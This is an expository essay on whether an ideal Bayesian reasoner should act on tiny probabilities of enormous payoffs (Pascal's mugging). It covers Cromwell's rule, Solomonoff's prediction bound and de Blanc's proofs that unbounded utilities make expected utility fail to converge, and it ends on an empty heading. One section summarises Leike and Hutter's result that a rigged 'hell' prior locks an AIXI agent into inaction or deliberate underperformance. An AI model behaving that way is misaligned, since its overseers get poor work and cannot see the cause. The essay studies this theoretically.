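# Should an Ideal Bayesian Reasoner Give Weight to Tiny Probabilities of Enormous Payoffs?

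## The question and the ideas needed to state it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the results of its choices are uncertain. The standard rule is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This rule gives sensible results for insurance, dice and most everyday risks. It is harder to defend when a possible payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else at stake. Blaise Pascal made the most famous argument of this kind in the 17th century. He argued that eternal life with God has infinite value, so anyone who gives God's existence any probability above zero should bet on it.

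In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, described a version that involves no infinities. A stranger asks you for five dollars. He says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside the simulated world you live in to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a finite number far too large to write out. Yudkowsky would not pay, and almost nobody else would either.

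Yudkowsky worried about a machine in the same position. A person dismisses the stranger and acts on the assumption that he wants a quick five dollars. An AI built to calculate the probability, rather than dismiss it as "small", would have to multiply it by 3↑↑↑↑3. The AI would not correct the parts of its program that looked unreasonable because, as Yudkowsky put it, "An AI is its code." Pascal's original wager has an easy reply. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven, and the infinite payoffs on both sides seem to cancel. But finite payoffs cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. Otherwise, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, determines what the AI does.

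The mugger's story is a tail hypothesis, meaning one with a tiny probability and an enormous payoff or loss. The puzzle is how an ideal reasoner, with no limits on computation or logical knowledge, should treat such hypotheses, and it might be right to pay the mugger.

### Credence and evidence

The central idea of Bayesian epistemology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, is that beliefs come in different strengths. Philosophers call these strengths credences and measure them from 0 to 1. A reasoner's prior is the credence it has before some piece of evidence arrives. Bayes' rule then fixes the new credence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

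posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, illustrates this with a blood test. Suppose 1 donor in 100,000 has HIV, and a screening test is positive for 99.7% of infected donors and 0.2% of the others. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is then about 500. A positive result raises the odds that a donor is infected from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200, so the donor is still very probably uninfected.

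Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. One bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds. The donor starts about 16.6 bits below even odds and the test supplies about 9 bits, which leaves the donor about 7.6 bits below. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that a reasoner can easily overcome a deficit of twenty bits, a factor of 1,048,576. Someone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the sequence ends up firmly believing that this sequence occurred, though a minute earlier they would have given it less than one chance in a million. But a credence of exactly zero is infinitely many bits below even odds, so no amount of evidence can raise it.

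### Utility and the complexity prior

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the reasoner values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

A lottery with a 50% chance of 100 units of utility, a 30% chance of 300 and a 20% chance of 200 has an expected utility of 50 + 90 + 40 = 180. Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing good means to one's ends. The standard theory gives every outcome a finite utility, but it doesn't require an upper limit on utilities. The mugging depends on there being no such limit, because if each extra death is as bad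 as the one before, the mugger can make a threat as bad as they like by raising the number of deaths.

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior but not which prior to start from. Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in the 1960s, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007). Solomonoff's method represents each hypothesis as a program for some fixed general-purpose computer. If the shortest such program is ℓ bits long, the hypothesis gets a prior of roughly 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the prior. This is also roughly the chance that coin flips, fed to the computer as input, would spell out the program. Choosing a different computer changes the lengths by at most a constant. This complexity prior is a formal version of Occam's razor. No computer can calculate the shortest lengths exactly, although it can approach them from above, so only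 an ideal reasoner could use this prior exactly.

An explanation's length in English is a poor guide to the length of the equivalent program. "Thor threw it" is a shorter explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulated Thor's whole mind would be much longer than one that simulated electromagnetism. The program for the mugger's story would also be longer than the story suggests, because it has to specify the physics of the outer universe, the stranger's link to it and some reason for wanting five dollars. Yudkowsky grants all this but finds that the extra length does not make the probability small enough to offset the payoff. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for any practical purpose, 3↑↑↑↑3.

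### Enormous numbers with short descriptions

The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), which is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it

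The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far too few to write out the digits of 3↑↑↑3. Yet the program that computes it is short. It needs a rule for multiplying, an instruction to repeat that rule, and an instruction to repeat the repetition. A fourth arrow adds one more layer, or a handful of bits. The program would take extremely long to run, but a complexity prior counts only its length, not its running time or memory. Yudkowsky considered penalising those too but was uneasy about it, because such a penalty might make it reasonable to conclude that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less memory to compute.

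Most large numbers have no short description. According to Hutter, up to a constant, no whole number n needs more than log n + 2 log log n bits to describe (with logarithms to base 2), and most numbers need at least log n. A typical number n therefore has a complexity prior of about 1/n or a little less. If a mugger promises n lives and n has no pattern, this low prior already cancels the size of the payoff. The problem comes from the rare numbers that are vastly larger than the length of their descriptions would suggest.

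### Bostrom's smaller mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) retells the case, with much smaller numbers, as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him, or 1 util. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the money. Pascal reasonably replies that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100.

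The mugger then claims magic powers that can produce any finite amount of utility. Pascal gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. The mugger names his offer only after hearing this credence: 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life. Pascal values every happy day equally, and his utility has no upper bound. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 utils for him, while giving up the wallet loses him 1 util, so he hands it over.

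The argument depends largely on the order of the conversation. Pascal commits himself to a credence before he hears how much he is being promised, although a minute earlier he had insisted that the size of the promise matters. If he had been more careful, he would have asked about the size first.

Yudkowsky objects instead that 10¹⁸ is far too small. He would readily give less than one chance in 10¹⁸ to a random person's being the lord of a simulation, which would make the offer a bad one. He argues that a payoff needs at least two exponentiations to grow faster than a complexity prior shrinks. Each bit added to the description halves the prior. If the bit is added to a number written out in full, the payoff doubles, so the product of payoff and prior stays the same. If it is added to an exponent, the exponent doubles, which squares the payoff and so increases the product.

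The table shows how improbable, in bits, the mugger's story would have to be for its probability times the payoff to equal 1.

| Payoff | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| A googol, or 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| A googolplex, or 10 to the power of a googol | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 3↑↑↑3 | about 1.6 times a tower of 7,625,597,484,986 threes |

A story about lords of the simulation could easily take more than 332 bits to specify. It could not plausibly take a googol bits, which is 10²⁰ times the number of atoms in the observable universe, so complexity alone does not protect the reasoner from payoffs that would take that many bits to offset. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) also proves that for a broad class of unbounded utilities the expected utility sum does not converge, which leaves the reasoner no way to choose by expected utility.

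### High stakes are not enough

A Pascal's mugging requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* stresses. People often use the term for any argument with high stakes, which is why Yudkowsky came to regret coining it. Yudkowsky (2009) explains in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* how the confusion arises. Someone notes that a payoff is large and adds that the argument would therefore work even if the probability were tiny. The listener then comes to think that the probability *is* tiny, and stops listening.

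A 10% risk of catastrophe is about three bits below even odds. People insure their houses against much smaller risks, and even someone who ignores very small probabilities would take this one into account. People may dispute the 10% estimate, but that is an ordinary disagreement about evidence. The comparison with Pascal is a stronger objection to multiplying a minute *change* in the risk by an astronomical number of future lives. But Yudkowsky holds that even numbers on the scale of the known universe, around 10⁸⁰, are too small to cause the problem he had in mind.

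### Three questions about the mugger

The claim that a reasoner can "ignore" the mugger can mean any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

Must the reasoner give the mugger's story a probability above zero? If the probability is zero, then probability times payoff is zero whatever number the mugger names. But the reasoner could then never come to believe the story, even if the mugger tore open the sky.

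If the probability is as small as one over the payoff, their product never gets much above 1, and a bigger threat is no more persuasive than a smaller one. A complexity prior does not make the probability that small for a payoff of 3↑↑↑3. Something else would have to lower it, such as the leverage penalty Robin Hanson suggested, which cuts a hypothesis's prior in proportion to how many others you alone could affect if it were true.

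Whether a reasoner must choose according to the product of the probability and the payoff is a question about action, while the other two questions concern belief. A reasoner might accept that the probability is exactly 10⁻¹⁶ and the payoff exactly 10¹⁸, and still deny that it ought to hand over its wallet. It would then be rejecting or amending expected utility theory, and would have to say what rule it follows instead.

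The argument for paying the mugger assumes that the probability of the payoff must be above zero, that it cannot be as small as one over the payoff, and that the reasoner must multiply it by the payoff when choosing. Rejecting any one of these assumptions is enough to justify keeping the five dollars, and the reasons for rejecting each are largely unrelated.

The word "negligible" causes similar trouble. LessWrong's entry on Pascal's mugging says that short descriptions give outcomes such as saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives "non-negligible prior probabilities". Those probabilities are negligible by any ordinary standard, but the probability multiplied by the payoff may not be. A tail hypothesis has non-negligible weight in a choice when that product is large enough to change which act has the highest expected utility. The relevant probability is the difference the act makes to the chance of the outcome.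 If the mugger is exactly as likely to kill his victims whether or not he gets the money, the threat gives no reason to pay. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days, and Pascal's credence that he will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 utils. At the same credence, an offer of 1,000 days would have been worth a ten-trillionth of a util, and Pascal could have ignored it.

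## The case for ruling out no hypothesis in advance

The quickest way to reject the mugger's offer is to give his story a probability of exactly zero. Statisticians object to this regardless of the size of the payoff, because a reasoner who starts at zero can never learn that it was wrong.

### Cromwell's rule

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the British statistician Lindley (1980) objects to prior probabilities of zero because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, so a zero stays zero whatever the evidence. He found this "unreasonably rigid" and proposed an extra axiom that, when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them gets a probability of zero. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who advised the Church of Scotland in 1650 to remember that it might be mistaken.

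Lindley exempted logical truths from the rule. Once an accurate calculation has established the millionth digit of π, the other nine digits may have a probability of zero. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, later described the rule as a strengthening of the first law of probability, so that only logical consequences of what you already know get a probability of 1. According to Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, some people would extend the rule to logical facts too. That extension makes sense for people, who make mistakes in arithmetic, but an ideal reasoner doesn't need it.

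A reasoner can break the rule without noticing. Lindley imagines a scientist who treats a string of ones and zeros as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. The scientist never decided that a biased coin was impossible, but the model left no room for one. Suppose the scientist now treats the coin's bias as unknown. A hundred zeros will then lower the forecast chance of a one, but a string that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 will leave the forecast near one half, because half its digits are ones. A model in which each digit depends on the one before can learn the alternation, but not a string that repeats 011. Each model gives no weight to the pattern it fails to learn. Lindley advises working with a simple model that has a probability near 1 and keeping a little probability back for the others.

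Assigning zero probability also makes some disagreements permanent. If one scientist thinks a theory is possible and another gives it zero probability, no experiment can bring them to agree, because only the first can change their probability for the theory in response to the result.

Philosophers call a strict form of the rule regularity. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, defines it as giving probability 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to contradictions, and remarks that "undogmatic" would be a better name. He quotes a 1963 defence of it by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage: "Keep the mind open, or at least ajar." He also cites a betting argument by Abner Shimony. If you are certain that the mugger is lying, you should think it fair to pay a dollar for a ticket that returns a dollar if he is lying. At best you get your dollar back, and if he is telling the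 truth you lose it. But the argument is weaker than it looks, because you lose money only if something happens that you are certain won't.

Hájek points out that Pascal should welcome regularity. It supplies a premise that Pascal never argued for, namely that God's existence has a probability above zero. It also supplies the corresponding premise for the mugger, that his claim has a probability above zero.

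### A guarantee about prediction

Lindley's argument shows that a zero can do harm. Solomonoff's theory adds a measure of how much good a small positive probability does. Imagine a reasoner that sees a string of bits one at a time and states, before each, the probability that it will be a one. Some unknown process generates the bits. Solomonoff's predictor averages the forecasts of every computable process, with weights that halve for each extra bit of program length. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives Solomonoff's bound on its mistakes. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process, then

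expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

up to a constant that depends on the choice of computer. The factor ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the squared errors therefore add up to no more than about 347 plus the constant, even over an endless string. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

The proof depends on the true process having some weight, w, in the average. The predictor then gives any string at least w times the probability that the true process gives it, so the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's is never more than 1/w, however long the string. On average, the logarithm of this ratio grows at each step by at least twice the squared error of the forecast. The squared errors therefore add up, on average, to at most half of ln(1/w). Putting 2^−K in place of w gives Solomonoff's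 bound.

| Weight on the true process | Most that the squared errors can add up to |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 in a billion | 10.4 |
| 2^−1000, or about 10^−301 | 347 |
| 0 | no limit |

Lindley's first scientist is in the last row. If the digits are all zeros and the forecast is always one half, each digit adds a quarter to the total squared error, which reaches 25 after a hundred digits and keeps growing.

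Probably the best argument for open-mindedness is that keeping a hypothesis barely changes the reasoner's other probabilities. Assigning 10^−301 to one strange possibility lowers every other probability by a proportion too small to measure. If the possibility turns out to be real, that assignment is enough for the reasoner to learn it eventually, whereas a reasoner who had excluded it may keep making errors forever.

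This argument applies to forecasts but not to choices. As *Pascal's Muggle* notes, no hypothesis can predict an observation with a probability above 1 or below 0. A hypothesis with a weight of 10^−301 can therefore shift a forecast by at most 10^−301. Utilities need not be bounded, so the same hypothesis can shift an expected utility by any amount. Someone could accept everything Solomonoff proved, assign the mugger's story a probability of 10^−301, and still not know whether to hand over the five dollars.

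### When there are too many possibilities

Regularity runs into trouble when the possibilities, like the moments in an hour, are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, could include them all. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can each have a hundredth or more, and so on. Every possibility with a probability above zero is counted at some step, so all of them fit on one list. The possibilities left over must have a probability of zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a radium atom that has zero probability of decaying at exactly noon, although it could decay then.

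Tossing a fair coin forever gives the same result. Each particular sequence of n tosses has a probability of 2^−n, so each particular infinite sequence has a probability below 2^−n for every n. That probability must therefore be zero, even though one of the infinite sequences will occur.

Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, have tried to rescue regularity with infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and let x be the probability that it always lands heads. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has a probability of one half, and so must all the later tosses. The later tosses are themselves an endless series of fair tosses. If their probability of all landing heads is also x, then x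 = x/2, so x must be zero. To keep x infinitesimal, a defender of regularity has to say that the later series has a different probability of landing all heads from the whole series, though the two differ only in when they start.

Kenny Easwaran argued in 2014 that infinitesimals are also unnecessary. A probability model includes a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. That set includes outcomes with probability zero but excludes impossible ones, so the model already marks the difference that infinitesimals were supposed to capture. Infinitesimals also draw much finer distinctions than any in a person's confidence about ordinary matters.

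Gordon Belot complained in 2013 that Bayesians who follow the usual rules are too sure of themselves, because they are certain in advance that evidence will lead them to the truth. They give probability zero to the sequences of observations for which this fails, but in a topological sense of size those can be almost all the possible sequences. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that what they take to be Belot's stricter standard is worse. It requires a reasoner to give probability zero to every set that is small in the topological sense. Such a reasoner must be certain that, if a coin is tossed forever, the proportion of heads will never settle down but will keep swinging between values arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. No number of observed tosses would change its mind. They suggest judging modesty instead by whether people who disagree would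 come to agree as they shared more evidence. For that, it helps if they start by giving probability zero to the same things.

None of this gives a reason to dismiss the mugger. His story has a finite number of words, and all stories of finite length can go on a single list. A reasoner can give the first story a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, without reaching zero. Most points in an uncountable space must have a probability of zero, but nothing that a person could describe has to. Lindley's version of the rule for continuous quantities can still be satisfied, since it requires only that no interval have a probability of zero, so that the atom, for example, has some chance of decaying within a millisecond of noon.

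### Worlds that no program can compute

Even Solomonoff's predictor rules out some hypotheses. The bound on its total squared error holds only if the true process is computable. It fails for a sequence in which each bit is whichever value the predictor gave the lower probability, or zero if the two were equally likely. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, so its squared error is at least a quarter at every step and the total grows without limit.

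This does not contradict the theorem. No program can compute the predictor's probabilities exactly, and none can generate this sequence, so the average gives it no weight. Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include it would produce a new predictor with its own contrary sequence. The same construction works against any predictor. If the contrary sequence had positive weight in the reasoner's prior, the squared errors would have a finite total, and they do not. So every prior assigns zero probability to some fully specified way the world could go.

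"Rule nothing out" therefore has to mean "rule nothing out within some class", and the reasoner must choose the class before seeing any evidence. Solomonoff's class excludes only worlds that no program could produce. A critic of the mugger might propose also excluding worlds in which one person's five dollars decides the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 others. The reasoner could do this, but it would lose the guarantee for those worlds, some of which have short programs. It would also be rejecting computable hypotheses because their payoffs are inconvenient, which looks much more like wishful thinking than excluding uncomputable worlds does.

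### Dogmatic priors

A prior can give every computable world a positive probability and still make an agent behave like a fanatic. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses a Solomonoff-style prior over computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for almost any behaviour, some such prior will make AIXI stick to it.

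In Leike and Hutter's construction, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a whole future, with later rewards discounted. They choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves just as AIXI's original prior would lead it to expect for as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 for ever, which they call "hell". Their new prior gives half its weight to this environment and spreads a smaller share, say half of one per cent, over all environments in the original proportions. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior rules out no more hypotheses than the old one.

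Hell now has a hundred times the weight of everything else. If the agent disobeys, its expected reward is at most a little under 0.01, because it can earn at most 1 and has only a 1 in 101 chance that hell isn't real. If doing nothing is worth more than 0.01, the agent does nothing. As long as it obeys, the hellish environment and the original mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can shift the weight between them, and it never finds out whether the threat was real.

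AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, it will deliberately get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it", so it avoids this particular problem.

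The result shows that the choice of computer for a complexity prior can determine how an agent acts, even though it hardly matters for prediction. In this example, the original computer's programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which raises the limit on total squared error by about 2.4. But this change is enough to turn a capable agent into one that does nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar theorem by pairing every environment with a copy that punishes disobedience and giving the copy much more weight, while each original environment keeps at least a fixed fraction of its previous weight.

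This case differs from Pascal's mugging because hell has a high probability and the stakes have an upper limit. The theorem shows that open-mindedness constrains a prior very little. It requires each weight to be above zero, but the agent's behaviour depends on the weights' relative sizes. The agent still resembles a mugger's victim who always pays and so never sees what happens to people who refuse.

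Leike and Hutter agree that such a strange computer is an unnatural choice, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for a fair average over all universal computers and found that none exists. Requiring that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of standard. The other remedy is to make the agent experiment more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its credence, and acts for a while as if it were true. But testing the threat of hell would be a disaster if the threat were real, and Leike and Hutter note that one agent with a guarantee of eventually learning to act well must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful.

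### Whether fallibility sets a floor

So far the argument requires only that the mugger's story have some probability above zero. Many people feel that the probability can't be *too* small either, because nobody is that reliable. If you say that something has a one in a trillion chance, the chance that you have made a mistake is surely higher than that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the careful version of this thought. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe, X, is one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument, A, is sound. The probability you want is

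P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

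One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, far more than the risk it was estimating. It did contain one, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe a disaster that destroyed it. Their corrected estimate was lower, at under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a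 reassuring argument does not always mean that the danger is greater.

When we apply the formula to the mugger, its second term has two factors. One is the probability that your reasons for thinking he is lying are flawed, which might well be one in a thousand. The other is the probability that, if they are flawed, he really will kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. You can't work that out from your general unreliability, because you could be wrong about him in countless ways that involve no magic powers. Ord and his co-authors assume that almost any reasonable value for this second factor will be higher than the report's estimate. That is plausible for a new kind of collider, where experts had already described how a disaster might happen, but much less plausible for a story somebody has just made up.

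Treating the formula as a minimum for every probability gives impossible results in a lottery. Suppose there are 100 million tickets and one will win. You think each has a one in 100 million chance, but there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that you have misunderstood the lottery. If this raised every ticket's chance to at least one in a million, the chances would add up to at least 100 instead of 1. That you might have misunderstood the lottery gives you no reason to favour any particular ticket, so each ticket's chance stays about the same.

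Yudkowsky makes the same reply in *Pascal's Muggle*. His mugger asks whether he could really make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky admits that he couldn't and still refuses to pay. If his fallibility raised the probability of every arbitrary claim, he says, "my prior would sum to more than 1". The point is even stronger for an infinite list of claims, such as "The mugger will kill exactly n people" for every n. No two of these can be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but any fixed floor above zero would make the sum infinite. An open-minded reasoner, who gives every hypothesis some probability, must therefore give some of them arbitrarily small ones, and only finitely many rival hypotheses can have a probability above any given positive level.

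Yudkowsky concludes that a hypothesis must meet some condition before you need to worry about being overconfident about it, but he doesn't say exactly what the condition is. A natural candidate is that the hypothesis has a known mechanism or some evidence behind it. That would distinguish the collider from the mugger, at least until the mugger gives some evidence of his powers.

The mugger also asks Yudkowsky to imagine that the sky tears open. Yudkowsky agrees that he would then take the story seriously. But no evidence that a human brain could receive favours one hypothesis over another by a factor of more than about 10 to the power 10²⁶, so if that evidence would persuade him, his present credence must be at least one over that number. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, this is still enormous. Yudkowsky answers that if he saw the sky tear open, he would decide that his old credence had been too small,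 rather than simply apply Bayes' rule to it. He would have to see this happen, not just imagine it, to change his mind. He accepts that this is incoherent, but excuses it because he can't work out all the consequences of his beliefs.

An ideal reasoner can't use that excuse, because it has already worked out everything that follows from its prior and will never discover that it calculated the prior badly. If some evidence would raise its credence in the mugger's story to one half, and that evidence is L times more probable if the story is true than if it is false, then its odds on the story must already be 1 to L before the mugger has shown it anything. The alternative is a prior so small that even the torn sky would not persuade it.

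## Why expected utility can then fail to exist

A reasoner that gives every computable hypothesis some probability has infinitely many hypotheses to consider, so the expected utility of any act is an infinite sum, which may have no value. For example, suppose an act's possible outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome n has probability 2^−n. The probabilities add up to 1, but whether the expected utility exists depends on how fast the payoffs grow.

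| Payoff of outcome n | Probability × payoff, for n = 1 to 5 | Sum over all n |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5^n | 0.75, 0.56, 0.42, 0.32, 0.24 | 3 |
| 2^n | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | infinite |
| 2^(2^n) | 2, 4, 32, 4,096, 134,217,728 | infinite |

The middle row is the St Petersburg game, an 18th-century gambling puzzle. An infinite expected utility is useless for choosing between acts. If paying the mugger and refusing both have infinite expected utility, the rule "take the act with the higher expected utility" does not select either.

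Expected utility can also fail to exist when some outcomes are losses. If the outcomes in the middle row alternate between gains and losses, the terms are +1, −1, +1, −1, ..., and the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever. If we also divide the nth payoff by n, the terms become 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ..., and the total settles at about 0.69. But if we add the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain, it settles at about 0.35. Hypotheses about the world have no natural order, so neither total is the correct expected utility.

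Solomonoff's predictor also averages over infinitely many hypotheses, but each can shift a forecast by at most its own weight. If the predictor stopped after covering 99.9% of the weight, the remaining hypotheses could change its forecast by at most 0.001. Expected utility has no such safe cut-off, because the omitted hypotheses may contribute the largest terms.

### De Blanc's proof

A complexity prior shrinks quickly, so one might hope that its sums behave like the top row of the table. They do not if utility is unbounded and computable, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. His model treats the world as a function. The agent puts in a whole number, which stands for an act, and gets back a whole number, which stands for the result. It has tried finitely many acts and is now considering a new one, k. The proof assumes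 that:

- every computable function that fits the known results has a positive probability;
- some program can calculate, for each of these functions, a positive number that its probability is not below;
- utility depends only on the result and is unbounded, and some program can find results whose utility is as large in size as anyone likes.

A complexity prior satisfies the second assumption because any program for a function, not just the shortest, gives a lower bound on the function's probability.

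The proof needs a function that grows extremely fast. Suppose we number all possible programs from 0 and run each one on input k. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of programs 0 to x outputs, ignoring those that never stop. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

No program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that B exceeded some computable function f only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that some program computes its own position in the list, p, and outputs F(p) whatever its input. This program is one of those from 0 to p, so B(p) must be at least F(p), which contradicts F always being greater than B.

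De Blanc then uses B to build a hypothesis about the world for each number j. Let u be the program from 0 to j that outputs B(j). Under the hypothesis, the world returns the known result for every act the agent has already tried. For any other act, the world runs u to get B(j), then searches for a result whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value, and returns it. The hypothesis thus predicts that the agent's next new act will have enormous consequences, and the evidence can't count against it because it reproduces every result so far.

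Turning u into a hypothesis is a mechanical step, so a program can calculate a lower limit on the hypothesis's probability. It can therefore also calculate a number q(j) such that no hypothesis built in this way from programs 0 to j has a probability below 1/q(j). Since q is computable, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of these,

size of the utility ≥ B(j) ≥ q(j) ≥ 1 / probability

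so the probability times the utility is at least 1 in size. B grows without limit, so infinitely many different hypotheses contribute terms like this, and a sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more can't converge. If utility is bounded, on the other hand, the sum always converges. A computable utility function therefore gives every act a finite expected utility if and only if it is bounded.

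The result holds after any finite amount of evidence, so the agent can't avoid it by learning more. A harsher complexity prior doesn't help either. If each extra bit divided a hypothesis's probability by a million instead of by two, a program could still calculate a positive lower limit on that probability, and B would still grow faster than the limit shrinks. A prior that shrinks in proportion to the payoff itself does make the sum converge, but it must break the second assumption. To calculate how far to reduce a hypothesis's probability, a program would have to run the hypothesis to find its payoff, and it has no general way to determine in advance which programs will stop.

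### Policies, and four ways out

De Blanc extended the theorem in 2009 to agents that act and perceive repeatedly. Utility now depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions, and the agent compares policies, which are rules for choosing each act based on everything that has happened so far. If utility has no upper limit that a program could detect, the expected utility of every policy is +∞ or undefined. If it has no such lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is −∞ or undefined. If it has neither limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

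The environments in this proof feed the agent a fixed stream of perceptions regardless of what it does, so they cancel when it compares two policies. But a small change to the construction brings the problem back. Some environments can instead supply the immensely valuable stream only if the agent pays the mugger, and an ordinary one if it refuses, while a matching set rewards refusal. The sum of the differences between paying and refusing then has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of −1 or less, so it doesn't converge either.

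De Blanc mentions four assumptions that one could give up. He himself finds it questionable to assume that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their friends and not about the friends. If utility depends on the world itself, the proof no longer applies, but the sum may still fail to converge. One could also consider fewer hypotheses, but that means giving up open-mindedness about some computable worlds. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest option.

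The remaining option is a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example sets utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. This utility has no upper limit, but only environments with long programs can produce a lot of it, and those environments are improbable. De Blanc states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives program number i a weight of about 2^−i, because that program can produce only about log i units of utility.

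This isn't true for Solomonoff's complexity prior, which shrinks more slowly. Together, the environments that output some string of n bits and then only zeros have a weight of at least a fixed constant times 1/n², and most of them supply about n units of utility. Strings of length n therefore add at least a fixed constant times 1/n to the expected utility, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. So even an uncomputable utility function has to grow slowly enough for the particular prior if expected utility is to exist.

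### AIXI and goals other than reward

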